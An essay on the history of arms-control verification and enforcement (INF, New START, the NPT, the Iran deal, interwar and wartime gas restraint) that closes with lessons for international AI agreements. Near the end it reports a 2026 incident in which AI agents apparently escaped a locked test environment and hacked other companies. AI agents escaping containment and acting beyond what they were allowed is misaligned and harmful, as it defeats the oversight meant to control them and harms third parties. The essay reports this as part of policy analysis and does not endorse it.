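By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under mutual inspection, 1,846 of them Soviet. Negotiators knew that verification had gaps, and Moscow had used one. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned, which the Soviet Union had transferred without telling the United States. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith but stayed in the treaty. Only a few dozen missiles were involved, which presumably made that decision easier.

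### Inspections that governments refused

The naval treaties of the interwar years worked without inspectors, but armies and air forces were harder to watch because governments could call up civilians who had been trained as conscripts and make bombers in airliner factories. France would not accept limits on armies or air forces without inspections, because it wanted to be sure that Germany stayed weaker.

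Britain refused to be inspected because it wanted to hide shortages of arms rather than a secret surplus. In 1932 the Admiralty told the cabinet that stocks of war material had in some respects fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Britain had promised at Locarno in 1925 to help defend France against a German attack. Inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth, or, as the minister in charge of the navy put it, the "bareness of the cupboard". The United States similarly worried about letting Japan see its defences in the Philippines. The talks produced no agreement on armies or air forces, and Germany walked out of the main disarmament conference in October 1933.

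Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections would have worked because Allied officers had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and the British and French governments thought the officers had done it well. This account is too favorable, because German pilots and tank crews trained secretly in the Soviet Union in the 1920s, where Allied officers could not see them.

Iraq had a more personal reason to fear inspectors, because inspections could endanger Saddam Hussein himself. After the Gulf War, the United Nations made Iraq's disarmament a condition of the ceasefire and sent a special commission to enforce it. The Iraqi office that hid the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so questioning its staff would reveal how he was guarded. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, so inspectors had reason to search the places where he lived. The CIA had placed people on earlier inspection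 teams and reportedly used the visits to contact coup plotters. In 1998, Congress made removing Saddam official American policy.

Recordings of Saddam's meetings show his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspections almost only at the palaces and at sites linked to the security office. Senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might be protecting himself. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

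The inspections therefore largely achieved their purpose, but they didn't convince the United States. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had hidden so much before 1991, and for years afterwards, that finding nothing did not reassure them.

Debs and Monteiro think no inspection could have proved that Iraq had nothing. Coe and Vaynman reply that a permanent and very dense inspection force could have, citing the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which settled the matter after the invasion at modest cost. But the group was working in an occupied country whose government had fallen. Its success shows that the facts could be found, but not that Saddam could have allowed such a thorough search and stayed in power. Coe and Vaynman make this point themselves.

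### Which technologies can states inspect?

Dozens of states let foreign inspectors into their nuclear plants, even though inspections can be dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe explain this with two features of a technology.

One feature is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the two uses need different factories, where states deploy the equipment, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look. The other is integration, or how widely a state uses the technology across its armed forces and economy. Inspecting a widely used technology exposes many other secrets.

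| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles after 1970 | Satellites and spies, or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspections over a narrow area: nuclear materials | Almost no workable agreement: cyber weapons, satellites after 1970 |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so inspectors see little besides nuclear work. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage, but they didn't mention any danger to German forces outside the nuclear industry. They also expected inspections to help them by showing Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason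 to attack.

Verification was an obstacle to banning anti-satellite weapons. When the superpowers discussed a ban in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said the shuttle was civilian but could not work out how to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections might reveal too much about American satellites.

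Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 weapon technologies, splitting some by period to make 29 cases. They count 23 as strong support, one as moderate and five as neutral. It is somewhat suspicious that no case counts against the theory, especially since they did the scoring themselves. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support because no agreement limits them, but it isn't clear that any government wanted one. They expect almost no agreements on technologies like biological weapons, but they count the biological weapons ban as moderate support because it has no verification. That seems fair, given that the Soviet Union violated it. The theory is more useful for explaining what sort of checks a treaty will have than for predicting whether states will keep it.

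The INF Treaty's inspections had an end date because armies use shorter-range missiles for many more jobs than intercontinental ones, so long-term access to bases and plants would have exposed more than it would for intercontinental missiles. Each side accepted close inspection for thirteen years and would then rely on its own intelligence.

### How the 1987 treaty ended

INF inspections ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began flight tests of a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. American officials raised the issue with Moscow in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. By early 2017 they were reporting that Russia had deployed the missile.

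The treaty let a state test a missile at any range from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond the 500 km limit from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Either test alone might have looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

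Russia denied this. It said the missile could fly no further than 480 km, and in January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists a launcher and a missile container. American officials stayed away and said a display could not establish the missile's range. Russia also charged that launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile.

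The complaint about the Romanian site was the more serious one. The site used a launcher from the same family that fires Tomahawks from warships, but the United States said the site lacked the software and equipment to fire them. Inspections might have settled both disputes, but the treaty no longer provided for them. Even the old inspections would probably have missed the 9M729, because they covered the gate at Votkinsk and the declared missile bases, and a different company, Novator in Yekaterinburg, designed the missile.

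American intelligence therefore found the violation years before Russia deployed the missile, without any inspectors. That was early enough, but the American response did not change Russian behaviour. The Obama administration complained, and the Trump administration added sanctions on two Russian companies in December 2017 and began research on an American equivalent, as the treaty allowed. Washington also had difficulty persuading its allies, because it did not want to reveal how it knew. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Carnegie and Carson on this "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that publishes its evidence of cheating may lose the ability to detect later cheating. NATO governments did not jointly accuse Russia of violating the treaty until December 2018.

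The United States gave notice in February 2019 and left the INF Treaty on 2 August. Russian cheating gave Washington legal grounds and allied support for leaving. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building. Most of China's land-based missiles fell within the banned range, and the missiles Washington could now build could be used to counter China. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the type Russia had complained about, and in 2024 it deployed a launcher in the Philippines that can fire Tomahawks.

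Trachtenberg's *Overselling and Underperforming* (2021) makes much the same charge as Dodge and treats Russian cheating as routine. The INF Treaty's record fits that view better after 2008 than before, since Moscow did destroy its SS-20s. Russia also limited its violation while the treaty lasted. It disguised its tests and, by American accounts, had fewer than a hundred of the new missiles at the end of 2018, compared with several hundred SS-20s in the 1980s. After the treaty collapsed, Russia had less reason to hide. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it said that it no longer felt bound by its promise not to deploy such weapons first.

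### New START without inspectors

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it let inspectors check what satellites could not see. Each side could make up to eighteen short-notice inspections a year. Inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts opened its nose so they could count the warheads, which could stay under covers that hid their design. The two governments also exchanged figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved. By early 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

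Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. In early 2021 President Biden agreed to extend the treaty for five years without conditions. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, quotes Senator Mitch McConnell's complaint that Biden "gave it up for free" and lost his leverage over Russia. It is hard to know whether a tougher bargain would have brought the inspectors back. In August 2022, six months into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, saying that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America. In *New New START or New Finish?*, a podcast episode from that November, Lewis and Stein (2022) discussed how anyone could run inspections during a war.

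Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits, and both sides then stopped sharing data. American confidence in Russia's compliance dropped quickly. In January 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, and that it could not be sure without inspections and data. Neither country abandoned the limits over this. A small excess in a force of 1,550 warheads would not have let Russia win a war, so both could tolerate that uncertainty.

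In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did too. The two governments never signed anything, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had turned down Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that no dialogue was under way. In *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accuses Washington of wanting to be free to use its "breakaway" capability, which presumably means its ability to add warheads quickly.

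Both countries keep spare warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles and bombers. Loading bombers might take weeks, submarines months, and missiles in silos a year or more. Satellites can still count the silos, submarines and bombers, and might notice some of the activity around them, but they cannot count the warheads inside a missile. Each government therefore has to guess how many warheads the other has loaded, which is the number most likely to worry it.

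In late September 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026) reports that they made no commitment to cut their arsenals and that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller. Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply, Reuters reported.

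## What incentives kept states in when a rival seemed ahead?

Detecting a violation does little good unless the violator then loses something. In war, the most direct penalty is retaliation with the same forbidden weapon. The threat of this failed to prevent gas warfare in 1915 but probably helped prevent it in Europe in the Second World War.

In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, Germany, France and other powers promised not to use projectiles designed only to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the French lines. Germany's defenders argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. On that reading, the attack circumvented the declaration, though a separate Hague rule of 1907 banned poison altogether.

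Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, and its high command seems to have expected the Allies to be slow to respond to a gas attack in kind. But Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who led an army on the Western Front, thought the Allies would copy the method, and that the prevailing wind would let them use it far more often than the Germans could. British troops released chlorine at Loos five months after the German chlorine attack at Ypres.

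The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas and germ weapons in war but let states make and store them. Several parties, including Britain, reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A state could therefore keep its promise and still be ready to retaliate at once, so it gave up little security by signing. The ban was weak where retaliation was unlikely. Italy, a party to the protocol, used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas against China.

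### The gas that Hitler held back

By 1943 Germany had two nerve agents, tabun and sarin, that were far deadlier than anything the Allies had. On 15 May Hitler discussed gas warfare with Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, a director of the chemical company IG Farben. Ambros described the meeting to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal after the war. He had shown Hitler that Germany had met less than half of the General Staff's requirements for most types of gas. When Hitler asked what the other side was doing, Ambros said some countries could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler answered that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had good reason to think foreigners knew about it, and that if Germany used the new agents, other countries would soon copy them and make much more.

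He was wrong about what the Allies knew, and his mistaken belief that they had caught up seems to have supported restraint. Other false alarms, such as the missile gap, encouraged racing instead.

Ambros testified as a defendant and had good reason to present himself as the man who had talked Hitler out of gas warfare. According to HistoryNet, Speer's memoirs give much the same account, but Speer also had a reputation to repair, and he wrote two decades after Ambros testified. Ambros also told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal that the senior Nazis Robert Ley, Joseph Goebbels and Martin Bormann favoured gas, and that he and Speer resisted another push for it in August 1944. Ambros thought Hitler himself had not wanted to use gas. If so, the advice of May 1943 reinforced Hitler's existing reluctance.

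Historians have offered other reasons for that reluctance. War History Online mentions that Hitler had been gassed as a soldier in the First World War. *World War II air campaign*, on an amateur history site, points to the difficulty of delivering gas while the Allies were bombing Germany. Moral scruple is a poor explanation, since Hitler's government was murdering prisoners with gas in its death camps. Raymond Zilinskas, the historian of the Soviet germ weapons programme, called the restraint "a real mystery", according to Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017). The same article quotes David Moore, a former US Army toxicologist, who thought Hitler expected retaliation, though not necessarily with gas.

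Fear of retaliation still seems the strongest single explanation, because it did not depend on Ambros's mistake. The Allies had plenty of mustard gas and, by 1943, growing control of the air. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* recounts that in February 1943 Churchill told his chiefs of staff that if Germany gassed the Russians, Britain would answer by "drenching the German cities with gas on the largest possible scale". Hitler could not have read that note, but Churchill had made a similar threat in a radio broadcast the previous May. British planners feared retaliation too. In July 1944, after German flying bombs began to hit London, Churchill asked them to consider using gas first, and they advised against it, partly because Germany would reply.

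### Protection from an ally

A state without nuclear weapons cannot respond in kind to a nuclear rival. If it joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it also gives up the chance to do so later, unless an ally will respond on its behalf. Bell (2023) lists the means the United States has used to keep allies and adversaries from getting nuclear weapons, including defence commitments, arms transfers, troops stationed abroad, sanctions and help with civilian nuclear power.

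South Korea signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1975. In 1971, the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. President Park Chung Hee feared that the rest would follow, so he began secret nuclear weapons work and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned Seoul in 1975 that the purchase would endanger the whole security relationship, and Seoul cancelled it early the next year. South Korean interest in a bomb revived in 1977, when President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops, a plan he later shelved. Park seems to have worried more about losing American protection than about a North Korean breakthrough.

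Taiwan's rival, China, had already tested a bomb in 1964. Taiwan ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but violated it by continuing secret work under civilian cover. In 1976 Washington obtained a promise that Taiwan would not separate plutonium, but the work continued. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at the institute that ran the programme, was secretly informing the CIA, and in January 1988 he defected to the United States. Within months Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium. Taiwan could hardly refuse, since it relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel.

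Japan legally kept the means to make nuclear weapons while staying in the treaty. In January 1965, three months after the Chinese test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told President Lyndon Johnson that he personally thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did, and Johnson assured him of American protection. A 1969 Foreign Ministry paper recommended that Japan go without nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical ability to make them. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976. It now has a uranium enrichment plant, space rockets, and about nine tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, over a thousand times the IAEA's significant quantity. Inspectors monitor all of it. Much of the plutonium is the by-product of a failed energy plan, so it is not proof of a weapons plan, but China regularly complains about it. These capabilities are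 a large hedge, and they make the treaty easier for Japan to keep because it could respond quickly if the American guarantee failed.

### A state with less to lose

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, mainly at the urging of the Soviet Union, which was selling it reactors. It did not accept inspections until 1992, and inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect.

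Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. In 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, arguing that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

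The United States had no alliance with North Korea to end and almost no trade to cut. It could threaten war, but North Korean artillery could do enormous damage to Seoul. Koch and colleagues conclude that in three of their four cases, including this one, the violator cared far more about cheating than the enforcers cared about stopping it. They add that Washington switched from threats to inducements after signing the 1994 agreement, although North Korea had made concessions mainly under military threat.

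### Sanctions that nobody sees

These cases suggest that dependence on the United States kept states in. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) tests this idea with a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller finds that since Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred dependent states from starting nuclear programmes but have not stopped those already under way.

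Counting only the sanctions that were imposed misses the governments deterred by the threat of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten governments consider building a bomb and eight drop the idea because they need American trade and protection. The other two go ahead and continue even after Washington imposes sanctions. Someone counting only sanctions would find two failures in two attempts, although the threat had prevented eight programmes.

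Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* describes the pattern Miller set out to explain. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so afterwards, Iran and Iraq, neither of which relied much on Washington. Syria, whose secret reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, also fits the pattern. South Korea and Taiwan are apparent exceptions because they started programmes and then stopped. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, explains that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a running programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned.

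Miller's explanation is convincing for American allies but cannot account for the whole decline after 1980, because other things changed in the same years. Supplier states began to coordinate their export controls after India's 1974 test, the Soviet Union also pressed its allies not to build bombs, and most countries had joined the treaty.

Researchers have found it even harder to say what the treaty itself did. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked membership with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no clear link. According to a memo for the Stanton Foundation, most of the leading explanations of why states seek the bomb treat the treaty as irrelevant or marginal. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Countries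 that never wanted a bomb sign readily, so members would build fewer bombs even if the treaty had no effect.

In a 2016 article, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that some countries were more likely than others to join the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify it in each year, then compared members with non-members that were very similar on that and other measures. The estimated chance that a country was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

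CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that anyone can settle the question. Governments that want a bomb hide the fact, so a statistical model may pair a country that secretly wants one with a country that does not. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Historians also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few cases that changing a few dates can alter the findings.

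CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* reports that North Korea is the only state to have left the treaty, and that no state has made nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. North Korea came close to doing so, since it separated its first plutonium while still a member.

### When the reward disappeared

Iran accepted the limits in the 2015 deal in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying, and had reimposed all its sanctions by that November. Iran's oil exports collapsed. European governments tried to keep some trade going but achieved very little.

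Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. It then began to exceed them openly, announcing most steps in advance and citing a clause that let a party stop meeting its commitments if others did not meet theirs.

| Date | What the deal required | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | No more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium | Exceeded the limit |
| July 2019 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | Enriched to about 4.5 percent |
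| January 2021 | The same | Enriched to 20 percent |
| February 2021 | Extra access for inspectors | Ended it |
| April 2021 | Enrichment to no more than 3.67 percent | Enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade |
| June 2022 | Monitoring cameras | Removed them |

The gradual pace looks like bargaining, because a government in a hurry to build a bomb would not have waited a year or announced its moves. But each step shortened the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further. In March the American director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, partly over old uranium traces at undeclared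 sites. Israel attacked the next day, saying that Iran was close to a bomb, and the United States joined the attack on 22 June.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Iran declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The strikes probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about it.

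Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and that a ceasefire followed on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Analysts quoted in Hussain's *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (2026) recognised the old exchange of nuclear limits for sanctions relief. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that month that IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected inspections to go ahead.

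The sixty-day deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August without one. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto sanctions. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports new talks in early November. By 21 November the talks had stalled over the uranium stockpile, according to Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in early December that diplomacy was still possible but that Iran did not trust the United States.

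AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about its programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, reports its ambassador as saying that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security, since an attacker could use a list of nuclear sites to choose targets. But a government hiding uranium for a bomb would raise the same objections, so outsiders cannot tell whether Iran's are sincere, and they had the same problem with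 Iraq before 2003.

Rewards work only if the state receiving them expects them to last. Miller (2019) recommended that sanctions relief be prompt and meaningful, and that Washington put nuclear limits ahead of its other disputes with a state. A review of his work in ISSF, an online forum for scholars of international security, says the US exit from the 2015 Iran deal showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by a predecessor from the other party. That deal had a procedure for restoring UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but nothing comparable to restrain the United States.

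### Why do states comply at all?

Chayes and Chayes presume that states mostly intend to keep their treaties. A government negotiates terms that suit it, and repeatedly reconsidering whether to comply would take a lot of resources. They attribute most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative ability, or the time it takes to change an economy or an army. Governments also want to be members in good standing of the arrangements they depend on, and they comply more readily with rules that seem fair. Chayes and Chayes conclude that the best response to a breach is usually to ask for an explanation and offer help, because sanctions are costly and states seldom use them.

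The American chemical weapons stockpile fits this account well. The United States missed the treaty's final deadline of April 2012 by eleven years because destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive, and people living near the plants objected. No one thought the country was secretly keeping an arsenal.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom reply that such cases are weak evidence about harder ones. States keep shallow treaties without much enforcement. A deeper treaty requires a state to give up something it wants, so the state stands to gain more by cheating, and a harsher punishment is needed to deter it.

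When states are racing, Downs and his colleagues' emphasis on punishment explains compliance better than the view that states break agreements because the wording is vague or they lack the means to comply. Neither problem caused the Soviet Union to break the germ weapons ban. Taiwan's scientists understood what their government had promised, and they stopped their nuclear weapons work when the United States made them. Fairness also matters, though. Koch and colleagues find that governments are more likely to break agreements that others force on them, such as the Versailles Treaty, which even democratic German governments evaded.

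An essay from the Hoover Institution is much more pessimistic and argues that "States sign agreements when they must, but break them when they wish." Its examples include Weimar Germany, Iraq and North Korea, but it does not mention South Korea, which dropped its French plutonium plant, or the many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that never tried to build a bomb.

### After detection

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that arms control experts had spent too much effort on catching violators and too little on what would happen next. A government tempted to cheat will consider how its rival would respond. It can obscure the evidence or blame the other side, and a democratic rival may find it easier to doubt the evidence than to ask voters to pay for a response. Condemnation alone will not deter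 a state that has already gained a military advantage.

If a state detects 90 percent of violations but responds to only a fifth of those it detects, cheating has an 18 percent chance of drawing a response. In the earlier illustration of Coe and Vaynman's model, that would deter a programme that takes ten periods on average, where deterrence requires a 16 percent chance, but not one that takes five, where it requires 43 percent.

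The Krasnoyarsk radar supports Iklé's argument. When the ABM Treaty was signed, American officials thought the Soviets were very unlikely to build an illegal radar because the United States would almost certainly detect it. Moscow built one anyway. According to Koch and colleagues, Soviet leaders assumed that the American response would be tolerable. Koch and colleagues want governments to work out the likely violations and their own responses before signing, though they admit that officials dislike being seen to prepare for cheating. The 1963 test ban safeguards and the 1936 escalator clause were two early attempts at such planning.

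A government will accept stricter limits if an exit clause lets it leave lawfully, because its survival then does not depend on a rival's honesty. It also has less reason to cheat in secret, and its notice gives others time to respond. The notice period therefore needs to be long compared with breakout time. Japan's two years' notice was useful to the United States because a battleship took about four years to build. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period would be too short for a rival to build its own bomb, but it leaves time for diplomacy or a threat.

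The main objection is that a state can collect a treaty's benefits, then withdraw and keep them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with plutonium it had produced as a member, and Iklé's question then applied to withdrawal as much as to cheating. In 2009 the UN Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the treaty, but it did not set a penalty.

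## What do these cases suggest for agreements on artificial intelligence?

Treaties can limit battleships and missiles because these are physical objects that states have to build and store. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy quickly and run wherever there are enough suitable computers. Researchers still look to arms control for guidance on AI, mostly because no other field has as much experience with rivals checking each other's promises.

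### Lessons that researchers have drawn

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, drew nine lessons from the attempts to control atomic energy after the Second World War. Radical proposals can become official policy, as the Baruch Plan did, but support for them may be cynical or short-lived. Secrecy can do harm, and governments tend to muddle through with short-term aims and poor information. In atomic policy towards Britain, for example, American officials could not find their own copy of a promise that Roosevelt had signed. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that cooperation can cost a state technology or military strength. The clearest such loss came in 1961 and 1962, when the Soviet Union had nearly eight months of atmospheric tests to itself. They caution that the atomic talks are a single case, and that little historical work exists on the Soviet side.

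Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, was somewhat more hopeful in 2019, arguing that established norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. Experts did help in 1986, when American environmentalists and Soviet academicians put seismometers near Semipalatinsk. But Ovchinnikov, also an expert, lobbied for germ weapons. Maas also warned that many military AI systems will suffer "normal accidents", failures that are bound to happen sometimes in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. He therefore thought promises of "meaningful human control" would be largely inadequate.

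*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) compares many weapons and argues that arms control depends on whether states want a limit and whether the limit can work. States want one when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising compared with its military value. A limit can work if it is clear, states can comply and check on one another, and few countries have to join. The cases support most of this. The ABM and INF treaties both ended partly because of countries outside them, and the words "currently consisting of" nearly voided one of the ABM Treaty's main bans. Horror seems to matter less than usefulness, since Germany used chlorine in 1915 and Italy gassed Ethiopians who could not reply in kind. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) concludes that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that narrower limits may be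 possible.

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers only verification. An AI treaty would share several problems with nuclear treaties, because states would have to restrain companies as well as themselves, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats and track dual-use equipment across whole countries. Baker expected governments to accept less inspection for AI, which they then treated as a low security priority, though he thought this might change. He recommended building an incomplete verification system early, whose gaps states could close once they wanted to.

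The history of germ and nuclear weapons supports that advice. The IAEA was already inspecting Iraq when Iraq's secret nuclear programme came to light in 1991, and the stricter Additional Protocol followed six years later. The Biological Weapons Convention started with no inspectors and still has none.

*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes a dispute over whether nuclear analogies are useful or distract from what is new about AI.

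### What makes AI harder

The most basic difference between missiles and AI models is that models are easily copied. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles, but a company could not prove in the same way that it had deleted every copy of a model. A limit would therefore have to apply to training a model or running it on a large scale, much as the test bans restrict explosions rather than bomb designs.

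AI is also mostly a civilian technology with many uses. By Vaynman and Volpe's test, it belongs with cyber weapons, among the technologies on which they expect almost no workable agreements. Specialised AI chips are a narrower target for an agreement, but the chips that train a model can also run it for customers.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, whereas states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. A government that signed an AI agreement would have to bind firms that are racing both one another and foreign rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI paused its own model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry might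 have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

AI also progresses much faster than diplomacy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei describes models that could hardly produce a sensible line of code four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, which he runs. By comparison, the INF Treaty took seven years to negotiate.

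Race pressure also depends on how much harm a state would suffer by coming second. More nuclear weapons add little security once a state can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI. A lead might grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one country is six months ahead and its AI lets its researchers work twice as fast as its rival's. After a year it will be eighteen months ahead, measured in the rival's working time. If leaders believed this, they would have little reason to accept being second, which opponents of a crash hydrogen bomb programme were once willing to do.

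But the rival can copy published methods or steal the model, and its own AI will speed up its research too. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, so governments could be as wrong about a decisive AI lead as the US Air Force was about Soviet missiles.

### Counting chips

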